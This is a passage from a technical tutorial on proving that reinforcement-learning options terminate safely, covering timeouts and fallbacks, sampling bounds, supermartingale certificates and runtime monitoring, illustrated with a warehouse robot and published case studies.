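The engineer can merge the two timeouts into one state only if the same fallback works from both places. The robot can try the crossing again if it times out at the start, but in the pocket it needs the option that drives it out, because the crossing's policy would keep it in the forklift lane.

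Suppose this fallback always returns the robot to the start, and the robot tries again after every timeout. Each attempt reaches the door with probability 0.9778 and leads to a collision with probability 0.0014. Otherwise the robot starts over unharmed. The probability that it eventually reaches the door without a collision is therefore 0.9778 / (0.9778 + 0.0014), or about 0.9985, compared with 0.978 for a single crossing without a timeout.

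This improvement depends on the fallback, not just the timeout. If the robot timed out in the pocket and merely switched off its motors, it would be in as much danger as before.

The engineer has to verify that, from every state where the clock can run out, the fallback can start, avoid harm on the way and reach a safe place. In the model, the clock never runs out in the middle when the limit is even, but a real robot's movements may vary slightly in duration, so the check should include the middle as well.

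The fallback must also end, and if it has its own timeout, something else must take over when that expires. The chain of fallbacks must finish somewhere the robot can stay indefinitely, such as a parking bay away from the forklifts. The proof then doesn't require any further option to end. The clock should run outside the software it is meant to stop, or a crash could disable both.

### Nested timeouts

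When a parent option calls child options, their limits have to fit inside the parent's. Suppose the parent "get the door open" allows two crossings of up to six steps each. It also uses the fallback, which takes up to three steps, and "open the door", which takes up to four. The longest successful run is a failed crossing, a fallback, a second crossing and the opening of the door:

6 + 3 + 6 + 4 = 19 steps

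The parent therefore needs a limit of at least 19. With a limit of 12, the second crossing could start with only three steps left. It would reach the door in time with probability 0.90 instead of 0.978, and then only one step would remain to open it.

If the parent's clock can stop a running child, the child may end anywhere. The crossing, for example, could stop in the middle of the floor. How often this happened would depend on how much time the parent had already used when the crossing began. A semi-Markov option cannot depend on events before its own start, so the engineer would have to add the parent's remaining time to the state. A simpler rule is to start a child only if the parent's remaining time covers both the child's limit and its fallback. The parent's clock then never interrupts the child, and the child's measured stopping distribution stays valid. If the parent instead waits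 for a running child to finish, the parent may overrun its own limit.

A timeout in one option can also end a sequence of options early. Under Sutton and colleagues' definition, the combined option "cross to the door, then open it" skips the second part if the first ends where the second cannot start. If the crossing times out in the pocket, the combined option therefore ends there without trying to open the door. Its effect set must include every place where this can happen.

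Limits should count primitive steps or seconds, not calls to child options. Li and Belta train their agent in episodes of 200 option choices, a limit that bounds an episode's length only if every option ends. Even when every level has a limit, the limits multiply. If a parent makes up to ten calls, each child makes up to ten calls, and each of those lasts up to ten steps, a single run can take 1,000 steps.

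### A map of rooms and exits

A proof can also rely on a time limit that belongs to the simulator rather than to any option. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) revise their 2024 method, which builds a high-level planner on top of learned policies. One of their examples is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse with moving forklifts.

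The user supplies a map whose nodes are rooms. Each room is an MDP that the agent can simulate without knowing its transition probabilities. When the agent enters a room, the planner picks an exit, and a policy trained for that exit runs until the agent leaves. The policy succeeds if the agent leaves by the chosen exit without entering a bad state. Each policy is thus an option that terminates at any of the room's exits.

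In the model, the agent's starting state in the next room depends only on the direction it comes from, not on exactly where it left the last room. This has much the same effect as the strong subgoal condition. The planner has to keep track of the direction, because a policy that is safe from one entrance may lead to a bad state from another.

The rooms are too large to analyse directly, so the agent learns a small, finite *latent model* of them. A learned function maps each real state to a latent state, and a *latent policy* chooses actions from the latent state alone. The agent learns the model and the policy together. The engineer can then exactly calculate the policy's value in the latent model. A run that leaves by the right exit after i steps counts as γⁱ, and every other run counts as 0.

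The planner uses an even smaller model, with one state for each way of entering a room. Choosing an exit leads to the next room with a probability equal to the policy's value, and otherwise to a *failure sink* that the agent cannot leave. If the agent crosses one room in i steps and the next in j, multiplying the two values gives γⁱ · γʲ = γⁱ⁺ʲ, the correct discount for the whole trip. Delgrange and colleagues prove that this model gives the same result as the full environment when the policies' values are exact.

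The sink includes every run that enters a bad state, takes the wrong exit or never leaves the room. Because of discounting, it also includes a share of the runs that succeed. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always takes the right exit after ten steps has a value of 0.904, so 9.6% of its runs end in the sink in the model. The value is a cautious estimate of the probability of success, but the probability of reaching the sink does not measure how often the robot will need a fallback.

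### How the simulator's limit enters the guarantee

The latent model is only approximately correct. Let L be the average difference between the model's prediction for the next latent state and the true probabilities, over the states the agent visits in the long run. To define this average, Delgrange and colleagues assume that the agent reaches a *reset state* with probability one under any policy and starts again. In their training, each episode ends in success, failure or an eventual reset.

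The error bound follows in three steps:

1. Averaged over the states that the agent visits, the gap between the real value and the latent value is at most γL / (1 − γ).
2. The agent spends a share ξ of its steps in the reset state. The gap there contributes ξ times its size to the average, so it is at most the average gap divided by ξ.
3. The value in the reset state is γ times the value at the start of an episode. The gap at the start is therefore at most L / (ξ(1 − γ)).

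The bound grows in proportion to the average episode length, which is 1/ξ. If the agent spends most of a long episode stuck in one place, that place dominates L. The model could then have a low average error and still be wrong about the few steps before the agent got stuck.

The robot's crossing shows how strongly the bound depends on the simulator. The table uses γ = 0.99 and ignores the reset step itself.

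| Episode limit in steps | Average episode length | Largest L that keeps the bound below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 0.00023 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.000042 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 0.0000046 |
| None | infinite | none |

If the deployed robot has no such limit, the assumption fails, because a robot in the pocket never reaches the reset state. The simulator's value of ξ no longer applies, and the bound may be infinite. L may also change, because the robot now spends its time in different states.

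The designer can keep the assumption by giving the real robot a timer. When the timer runs out, the agent in the theory returns to the start in a single step, but a real robot has to drive there or wait for somebody to move it. The reset is therefore a fallback that also needs a safety argument.

The limit also has to be visible in the state. The grid world used in the experiments includes a step counter, so a model of it can predict a reset after a fixed number of steps. The other test environment, based on the video game Doom, gives the agent a camera image and its velocity, angle and health, but no step counter.

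Another theorem extends the bound from single rooms to the whole controller. The new bound adds the error in predicting where the agent enters each room and multiplies the average loss within rooms by a constant K. The theorem also requires training in each room to cover all the states the agent will visit there. In the 2024 proof, K depends on a ratio raised to the power of the number of states. The ratio compares how often the agent starts in a given state during training and in use. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, this factor is above 13,000. The theorem shows that better room models lead to better predictions for the whole task, but the bound may be too large to be useful.

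### What the case studies measured

Delgrange and colleagues trained four policies per environment, one for each direction. The agent had to reach a distant goal while avoiding moving adversaries. They then reused the same policies with more rooms and adversaries. An ordinary deep reinforcement learning agent struggled to learn the task even in the nine-room grid.

| Environment | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
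|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 14 | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

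The predictions for Doom are close to the measurements. In the grid world, they are too high in every case, by a factor of more than 40 in the second row. Delgrange and colleagues consider them consistent because they lie between the measured value and the success rate. But an engineer who used the latent model to choose a timeout could easily make it too short. With γ = 0.99, the measured value of 0.010 means that at most about 3% of trips reached the goal within 100 steps, and that the successful trips took more than 400 steps on average. The predicted value of 0.434 would require at least 10% of trips to finish within 100 steps.

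The formal bounds are too loose to be informative. The estimates of L range from 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in Doom. With γ = 0.99, even an L of 0.32 allows an average error of about 32, although the values themselves lie between 0 and 1.

The estimates may exaggerate the model's error, because they equal one minus the average probability the model gave to the latent state that came next. For a fair coin toss, a perfect model gives each side a probability of 0.5, so its estimated loss is 0.5 even though its true loss is 0. The adversaries move randomly, which raises the estimates in the same way. The close match in Doom is therefore better evidence for the method than its bound is.

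### Time limits during training

A simulator that cuts off long episodes can make any option look proper. If the robot trains in 50-step episodes with one crossing in each, every crossing ends, after about 3.2 steps on average. Without the limit, 2.2% of them would never end. One sign of this problem is a cluster of runs that last exactly as long as the limit. If those runs were only slow, fewer will reach the limit when the engineer doubles it. In the robot's case, 2.2% of crossings still reach it.

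The limit can also change what the agent learns. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) distinguish limits that belong to the task from limits that only make training easier. If the limit belongs to the task, they add the remaining time to the agent's input, because the same state is worth less when little time is left. If the limit exists only in training, the agent should learn as if the episode had continued. It does this by *bootstrapping*, which means using its current estimate of the last state's value in place of the later rewards it did not receive.

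Suppose the robot is in the pocket, each step costs 1, there are no forklifts and γ = 0.99. Staying there forever has a value of −100. After a normal step, the agent moves its estimate towards −1 + γV, where V is its current estimate for the pocket. If it treats the cut-off as a real ending, it uses −1 alone for the last step. A robot that enters the pocket at step 2 of a 50-step episode makes 48 updates there, and one of them is the cut-off. The estimate then settles where

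V = −1 + 0.99 · (47/48) · V, so V ≈ −33

Suppose the robot can also call a worker, which gives a one-time reward of −50 and ends the task. Without bootstrapping, the agent compares −33 with −50 and learns to stay in the pocket. The simulator's 50-step cutoff hides this mistake in training, but in the warehouse the option never ends. With bootstrapping, the agent compares −100 with −50 and calls the worker.

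A hierarchical agent may face both an option's own timeout and a time limit that exists only in the simulator. The option's timeout still applies after training, so the option's input should include its clock. When the simulator's limit cuts off an episode in state s′ while option o is running, the higher level should bootstrap from Q(s′, o), the value of continuing o, rather than from the value of the best new option, because o would normally have continued.

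Training software has since made it easier to tell these cases apart. Gym, a widely used library of training environments, used to report the end of every episode with a single "done" signal. Since 2022, Gym and its successor Gymnasium have used separate signals for episodes that *terminated* and episodes that an outside limit *truncated*. Both signals apply only to whole episodes. When the robot's six-step limit stops a crossing in the pocket, the episode continues and neither signal appears, so the designer has to record the option's timeout separately.

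## Producing evidence of termination: sampling, certificates and model error

A timeout makes an option end, but the high-level model also needs the probability that the option reaches its target first. An engineer can estimate this probability by running the option many times, or prove a bound on it with a *certificate*, a function of the state with properties that a computer can check. Both kinds of evidence usually come from a simulator or a mathematical model, which may differ from the real robot.

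### Testing a ground robot's options

In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) trained and tested options for the Warthog, a four-wheeled ground robot. The robot had to drive around a building and reach a goal with probability at least 0.95. Each option drives it from one location and heading to the next. An option may start within 3.0 metres and 0.5 radians of its planned starting location and heading, and it ends within 1.0 metre and 0.4 radians of its target.

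The options were trained in a simple simulation where the robot always knows its exact position. Each option was then run 100 times from starts spread evenly over its entry conditions. Of the six options on the first route, three succeeded every time, and the others succeeded in 98%, 97% and 90% of runs. The weakest option needed to reach 95%, and further training raised its success rate to 100%.

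The next tests ran first in a more detailed simulation that included the robot's own software, and then on the robot itself. The paths from five simulated runs and four real runs were almost impossible to tell apart.

Neary and colleagues then blocked the route with a barricade. The high-level model switched to a route around the other side of the building, which needed four new options. The new route worked in all five simulated runs but failed on the real robot. One option could not end because the robot never reached the required heading. The likely cause was inaccurate simulation of turning on loose gravel. The researchers changed the option's entry and exit headings to make the turn gentler and retrained three options, after which the robot completed the route consistently.

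### What 100 successes prove

An option with success probability p succeeds in 100 out of 100 independent runs with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is below 5% whenever p is below 0.970. If all 100 runs succeed, 0.970 is therefore a lower bound on p at 95% confidence, for starts drawn in the same way.

The tests behind the bound can miss a rare trap. The warehouse robot's crossing ends at the door with probability 0.978, so there is an 11% chance that 100 test crossings all succeed and the engineer doesn't find the pocket. To show a success probability of at least 0.999, the engineer needs about 3,000 successes in a row.

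For ten options in sequence, the engineer usually wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold. One way to get this is to allow each bound a 0.5% chance of being wrong. If every option terminates in all 100 of its trials, the lower bound on termination probability is 0.948 for each option and 0.948¹⁰, or about 0.59, for the sequence.

This figure is low because the engineer can reuse each option's bound in other plans. If the engineer chooses one sequence before testing and needs a bound only for it, the same 1,000 successes support a bound of 0.970. Ten options whose success probabilities multiply to P all succeed in every trial with probability P¹⁰⁰, so the calculation is the same as for a single option.

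If the Warthog uses all six options in a row on its first route, their measured success rates after retraining multiply to about 0.951, just above the required 0.95. Replacing each rate with a lower bound, chosen so that all six bounds hold jointly at 95% confidence, gives a lower bound of only about 0.68 for the route. The four real runs alone support a lower bound of 0.47.

Repeated testing can also let a weak option pass by chance. Neary and colleagues keep training an option until it passes its test or uses up its training budget. If a test requires at least 95 successes in 100 runs, an option whose true success probability stays at 0.90 has a 5.8% chance of passing once and a 45% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The final bound should therefore come from new runs, with their number fixed in advance.

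### Time limits and starting states

Every test run is finite, so sampling measures how often an option ends within a time limit. A lower bound on the probability of ending within that limit also holds for the probability of ending eventually, but no number of test runs can show that this probability is one.

A sampled success rate is also an average over starting states, but the compositional theorem of Neary and colleagues requires a bound that holds from every entry state. The Warthog's average success rates are therefore not enough to apply the theorem.

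An option with an average success probability of 0.970 can still fail every time from 3% of its starts. At most 6% of starts can have a failure probability of one half or more, because a larger share would bring the average below 0.970.

The robot may also start an option from only a small part of the tested region. In the Warthog study, the goal of one option is the planned starting location of the next. An option that follows another therefore starts within 1.0 metre and 0.4 radians of that location, while the tests covered starts within 3.0 metres and 0.5 radians. Only about 9% of evenly spread test starts fall in the smaller region. Because the robot stops as soon as it enters this region, its real starts probably cluster along one edge.

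More tests from the states where the option actually starts would help, but there are infinitely many possible starting states, so the engineer needs a proof to cover them all.

### Ranking supermartingales

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. According to *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024), Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced *ranking supermartingales* in 2013 to prove that programs with random choices end with probability one.

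For an option, a ranking supermartingale is a function W that gives every state a non-negative number. While the option runs, the average value of W must fall by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step. If the option starts in s and runs for N steps, then

E[N] ≤ W(s) / ε

Each step the option runs lowers W by at least ε on average, and W starts at W(s) and cannot fall below zero, so the option runs for at most W(s)/ε steps on average. Because this average is finite, the option ends with probability one.

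If we remove the pocket from the robot's crossing, the middle leads to the door with probability 0.92 and to the start with probability 0.08. Let W be 2.174 at the start, 1.174 in the middle and 0 at the door. From the start, W falls by 1. From the middle, its average next value is 0.08 · 2.174 = 0.174, also a fall of 1. The crossing therefore takes at most 2.174 steps on average, and this bound is exact.

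With the pocket, no ranking supermartingale exists. The pocket leads only to itself, so W cannot fall there, whatever value it has.

In the loading bay, W can be the number of boxes. If boxes arrive with probability 1/3, the expected number falls by 1/3 per step, so the option takes at most three steps per box on average. If boxes arrive and leave with equal probability, the option still ends with probability one, but its average running time is infinite, so again no ranking supermartingale can exist. Failing to find one therefore does not show that an option can run forever.

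Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić (2016), in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination*, introduced a different function that can show this, the *repulsing supermartingale*. For a given set of states, it is non-negative inside the set and falls on average outside it, so the process tends to move away from the set. If boxes arrive in an unlimited loading bay with probability 2/3, the negative of the number of boxes is such a function for the empty bay, because it is zero when the bay is empty and otherwise falls by 1/3 per step on average.

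Ranking and repulsing supermartingales can also be used together. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, a number starts at 10 and the program ends when it becomes negative. The number falls by 0.5 per step on average while it is at or below 100, but above 100 it rises by 0.5 on average and may never come back. A ranking supermartingale shows that the program ends if the number never exceeds 100. A repulsing supermartingale shows that the chance of it ever exceeding 100 is less than 1 in 100,000. The program therefore ends with probability at least 0.99999.

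### Reach-avoid supermartingales

A ranking supermartingale does not show what the robot passes through on its way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added safety to it. For a target set, an unsafe set and a probability p below 1, let λ = 1/(1 − p). A *reach-avoid supermartingale* is a continuous function W that meets four conditions:

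1. W is at least 0 in every state.
2. W is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. W is at least λ in every unsafe state.
4. In every state outside the target where W is at most λ, the average value of W falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 in the next step.

If such a function exists, the agent reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state with probability at least p, from every starting state. The proof has three steps:

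1. Follow W along a run. Set it to 0 permanently if the run reaches the target, or to λ permanently if W first rises to λ or more.
2. Until one of these happens, W falls by at least ε per step on average. It cannot do this forever without becoming negative, so one of them happens with probability one.
3. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or less ever reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ = 1 − p. In all other runs, the agent reaches the target. It cannot have entered an unsafe state first, because W is at least λ there.

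For the robot, let the door be the target and the pocket the unsafe set. The following function, with ε = 0.001, proves that the crossing reaches the door with probability at least 0.978, for which λ is about 45.5:

| State | W | Average W after one step | Why the conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0.999 | W falls by 0.001 |
| middle | 0.999 | 0.998 | W falls by 0.001 |
| door | 0 | – | This is the target |
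| pocket | 45.9 | 45.9 | W is above λ, so it need not fall |

The remaining 0.022 is only an upper bound on the probability of failure. Once W has risen to λ, the proof no longer constrains the run. The agent may enter an unsafe state, run forever, or return and reach the target. If the pocket were a harmless alcove, the same function would prove the same bound, but any run that failed to reach the target would be safe but endless.

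A run stays undecided until W reaches 0 or λ, which takes at most 1/ε steps on average, or 1,000 here. If the designer instead requires ε = 0.1, W can be 0.9 in the middle and 36 in the pocket. The average time is then at most 10 steps, but the proven probability falls slightly, to just under 0.972.

### Training and checking a certificate

For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, nobody can write down W state by state. Žikelić and colleagues use one neural network for the policy and another for W, and train them in a loop:

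1. A *learner* trains both networks to meet the conditions at a sample of states.
2. A *verifier* checks the conditions over the whole state space.
3. If the verifier finds states that break a condition, it sends them to the learner as new training examples, and the loop repeats with a finer grid.

The verifier checks the fourth condition at the points of a grid. It also calculates a number K that limits how quickly the expected change in W can vary between nearby states. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, it is enough to show at each relevant grid point x that

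E[W(next state)] < W(x) − τK

The margin τK covers the states between the grid points. The method requires a model of how the system responds to each action and how its random disturbances behave. It also scales poorly, since a grid with 300 points per dimension has 90,000 points in two dimensions and 8.1 billion in four.

On three simulated tasks, the method proved reach-avoid probabilities of 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%. The simpler approach of finding a ranking supermartingale and then adding safety proved 83.4% and 47.9% on two of them and failed on the third.

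The verifier can also reject a policy without showing that it is bad. In another experiment, Žikelić and colleagues trained policies for three tasks only briefly, then looked for certificates without changing the policies. They found none. When the learner could also change the policy, it found certificates for two of the tasks, with proven probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9%. An engineer who verifies a fixed option may therefore have to retrain it to get a proof.

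### Certificates for a sequence of options

In CLAPS, the compositional method described earlier, Žikelić and colleagues train one certificate for each option. A long sequence needs each option to succeed with high probability, so the researchers first prove a tighter bound on that probability from the same kind of certificate.

Instead of falling by a fixed amount, W now shrinks on average to at most g times its current value at each step, for some g below 1. They prove that a function that meets either condition also meets the other with suitable constants. Let L be the largest change in W per unit of distance, and Δ the longest distance the agent can move in one step. W can then rise by at most LΔ per step, so the agent needs at least N = ⌊(λ − 1)/(LΔ)⌋ steps to reach an unsafe state. During this time, the expected value of W shrinks by a factor of gᴺ, so

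P(target reached safely) ≥ 1 − gᴺ/λ

With g = 0.99, L = 5 and Δ = 0.1, the bound improves as follows:

| λ | Original bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.918 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9987 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |

CLAPS then works through an acyclic graph of regions, where each edge is an option that must take the agent from one region to the next without entering unsafe states. For each edge, it searches for the highest success probability it can prove, and it multiplies these probabilities along each path. Multiplying them is valid because each certificate covers every state in the region where its option starts.

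The test environment for CLAPS, Stochastic Nine Rooms, is a three-by-three grid of rooms with random disturbances. The agent has to travel between opposite corners without touching a wall. A single policy for the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and CLAPS could prove nothing about it. CLAPS proved bounds between 57.7% and 75.1% for nine options. The best path uses three of them, with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gives a bound of 33.0% for the whole journey.

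The other 67% may include runs that hit a wall and runs that never reach the next region. But none of the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted touched a wall, so it may also be mostly successes that the certificates are too weak to prove. The bound is low, but unlike a sampled success rate, it covers every starting state and has no time limit.

### Newer neural certificates

High probabilities are hard to prove because W has to rise steeply. For p = 0.999999, it must climb from 1 in the initial set to 1,000,000 in the unsafe set. If the two sets are one metre apart, W has to change by almost a million per metre somewhere between them, so the verifier needs an extremely fine grid.

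In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of W instead, so its output only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also calculate tighter limits on how quickly the networks' outputs can change. Their method proved a bound of 99.9999% on four two-dimensional tasks, averaging less than three minutes on each. With a limit of 30 minutes per run, their version of the older method proved 99.9% on one task, 80% on two others and no bound on the fourth.

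A trained agent may already contain a candidate certificate. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove this for a broad class of long-run properties that includes reaching a target. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step it spends in the target, its discounted value V(s) is higher in states from which it arrives sooner. If the agent arrives with probability one and there is a single limit on its average arrival time, then

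W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average.

For the crossing without the pocket, with γ = 0.9 and the reward continuing after the option ends, W is about 2.03 at the start and falls by at least 0.885 per step. This proves that the crossing takes at most 2.3 steps on average, close to the exact 2.17. When the pocket is included, V is 0 and W stays at 10 inside it, so the check fails. Checking how W changes from step to step therefore shows whether the option might run forever, which the discounted value alone does not.

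Abate and colleagues tested the idea on small grid worlds, calculating the values exactly and confirming the results with a separate verification program. A learned value function contains errors, so it is only a candidate certificate until a verifier checks it.

### Reaching the target and detecting it

These certificates prove that the agent reaches the target set, but the option ends only if its detector β fires there. W need not decrease inside the target, because the agent has already reached it. If β fails to fire at the door, the robot may therefore drive on into the pocket without violating any condition of the certificate.

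The engineer can cover detection by adding the detector to the model and making "the option has ended" the target. If the robot waits at the door and the detector misses it with an independent probability of 5% at each check, the certificate's values change only slightly. With W set to 0.002 at the door before detection and 45.8 in the pocket, the certificate still proves that the option ends with probability at least 0.978. If instead the sensor has failed permanently on 5% of arrivals, those runs never end, and no certificate can prove a probability above about 0.929.

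Detection errors can also make an option end in the wrong place. The real Warthog estimates its position from its own movements and sensors. The next option starts outside its entry conditions if the position estimate is wrong by more than 2.0 metres, or if the heading estimate is wrong by more than just 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

### When the model is wrong

A certificate for a learned model is a proof about the model. To carry it over to the real robot, the engineer needs a limit on the model's error. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. If this distance is at most δ for the next state, from every state where the option can be running, the probability of ending within T steps differs by at most Tδ:

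1. Start the model and the real system in the same state.
2. As long as they are in the same state, we can pair their random outcomes so that they move to different states with probability at most δ.
3. After T steps, they have separated with probability at most Tδ.
4. If they have not separated, they have either both ended or both not ended.

Suppose the engineer's data never included a robot rolling into the pocket, so the model assigns probability 0.92 to moving from the middle to the door. The real probability of rolling into the pocket is 0.02, so δ = 0.02. The model predicts that 99.4% of crossings end within four steps, but the true figure is 97.2%. The difference of about 2.2 percentage points is well within the limit of 4 · 0.02, or 8 points.

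The limit is most useful for short options. With δ = 0.001, a six-step bound of 0.978 becomes 0.972, but for an option that may take 1,000 steps the error could be as large as 1, so the model can't be used to prove anything about termination. Showing that δ is small also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the robot rolls into the pocket less than once in 1,000 moves, the engineer needs to observe about 3,000 moves from the middle in which it never does.

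Without a time limit, even the smallest error can change the answer completely. The table shows a robot that is already in the pocket and has a small chance of rolling straight to the door at each step:

| Chance of leaving at each step | Ends within 100 steps | Ends eventually | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 1 | 1,000 |

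The first two rows differ by only one in a million per step. Over 100 steps they are almost identical, but the probability of eventually ending is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. An error this small can therefore remove a real trap from the model or add one that does not exist.

Learned models are especially likely to remove traps. A neural network that predicts the next state often gives every state a probability above zero, so the pocket always has a way out in the model. The test for traps then passes for any option that has a stopping state, even if the real robot would stay trapped.

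### Certificates that tolerate errors

A certificate with some slack can survive a small error even without a time limit. If W never exceeds M, an error of δ changes its average next value by at most δM. A ranking supermartingale that falls by ε in the model therefore still falls by ε − δM on the real robot. The option is certain to end if

δ < ε / M

This is why a small model error can invalidate the proof when the chance of exit is low. If the robot has a 1% chance of leaving the pocket at each step in the model, it stays there for 100 steps on average. With ε = 1, W must be at least 100 in the pocket, so the proof holds only for model errors below 0.01. An error of exactly 0.01 could reduce the chance of leaving to zero.

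The same reasoning applies to reach-avoid certificates. Raising ε from 0.001 to 0.1 in the robot's certificate lowers the proven probability from 0.978 to just under 0.972, but increases the tolerated error from about 0.00002 to about 0.0028, a factor of more than 100.

If the engineer knows which numbers are uncertain, the proof can cover a range of values for them. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, add the unknown numbers to the state as quantities that never change, and search for a certificate that works for every value in the range. For the robot, a certificate that covers every probability of rolling into the pocket up to 0.03 can prove a success probability of nearly 0.967. Their program finds polynomial certificates automatically, and they tested it on random walks with continuous positions.

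The proof covers only the errors included in the model. If the engineer does not know about the pocket, no range for the other numbers will account for it. Mallik and Žikelić also allow the policy to depend on the unknown numbers. A robot that cannot measure how slippery the floor is cannot follow such a policy, so its engineer needs a proof for one fixed policy.

### Watching the certificate during operation

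An engineer can also check a certificate while the robot works. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that tracks how W changes and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that W is not falling as the proof requires.

In one example, a robot starts 10 units from a point and moves 0.01 units at each step. It slips backwards with probability 1/4 and otherwise moves forwards, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The robot stops at a distance of 1, after an average of 1,800 steps. The real ground may have a slope between distances 7 and 3, where the robot slips more often. If the probability of slipping rises to 1 at the steepest point, the robot can never pass it. If it rises to 0.75, the robot is certain to arrive but takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps on average.

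The monitor bets that the certificate is wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses its stake before each step. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies its wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the expected wealth stays the same. If it slips half the time, the wealth typically grows by about 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

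If the engineer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20. As long as the certificate holds, the chance of wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Giacobbe and colleagues found that the monitor detected local problems more easily when it gave more weight to recent observations and nearby states.

An option can still terminate after an alarm. If the probability of slipping rises only to 0.45, the distance still falls by at least 0.001 per step on average, so the robot's expected arrival time is at most 9,000 steps. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the option will terminate, because the monitor checks only the states that the robot visits. The robot may already be in a trap when the monitor detects it, so the alarm has to start a fallback that works from inside the trap.

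### Comparing the methods

The table includes the exact calculation for finite chains. None of the methods covers a faulty detector unless the engineer includes the detector in the tests or the model.

| Method | What it needs | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | A time limit and starts that match real use | A lower bound on ending in time, averaged over the tested starts, at a chosen confidence | The worst start, and any difference between the tests and real use |
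| Exact calculation | A finite chain with known probabilities | The stopping distribution and the probability of running forever | Errors in the probabilities, above all in which ones are zero |
| Ranking supermartingale | A known model in which W falls everywhere outside the target | The option ends with probability one, within a known average time | Harm on the way, and options that usually but not always end |
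| Reach-avoid supermartingale | A known model, a target set and an unsafe set | A lower bound on reaching the target safely from every start | What happens in the other runs, which may never end |
| CLAPS | A reach-avoid certificate for each option | A lower bound for a whole sequence | The same, with a larger unproved share for longer sequences |
| Certificate for a range of models | Limits on each unknown number | The same guarantee for every value in the range | Errors that nobody included, and policies that depend on unknown values |
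| Runtime monitor | A certificate and a view of the robot's state | A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm | States the robot has not visited, and what to do after an alarm |
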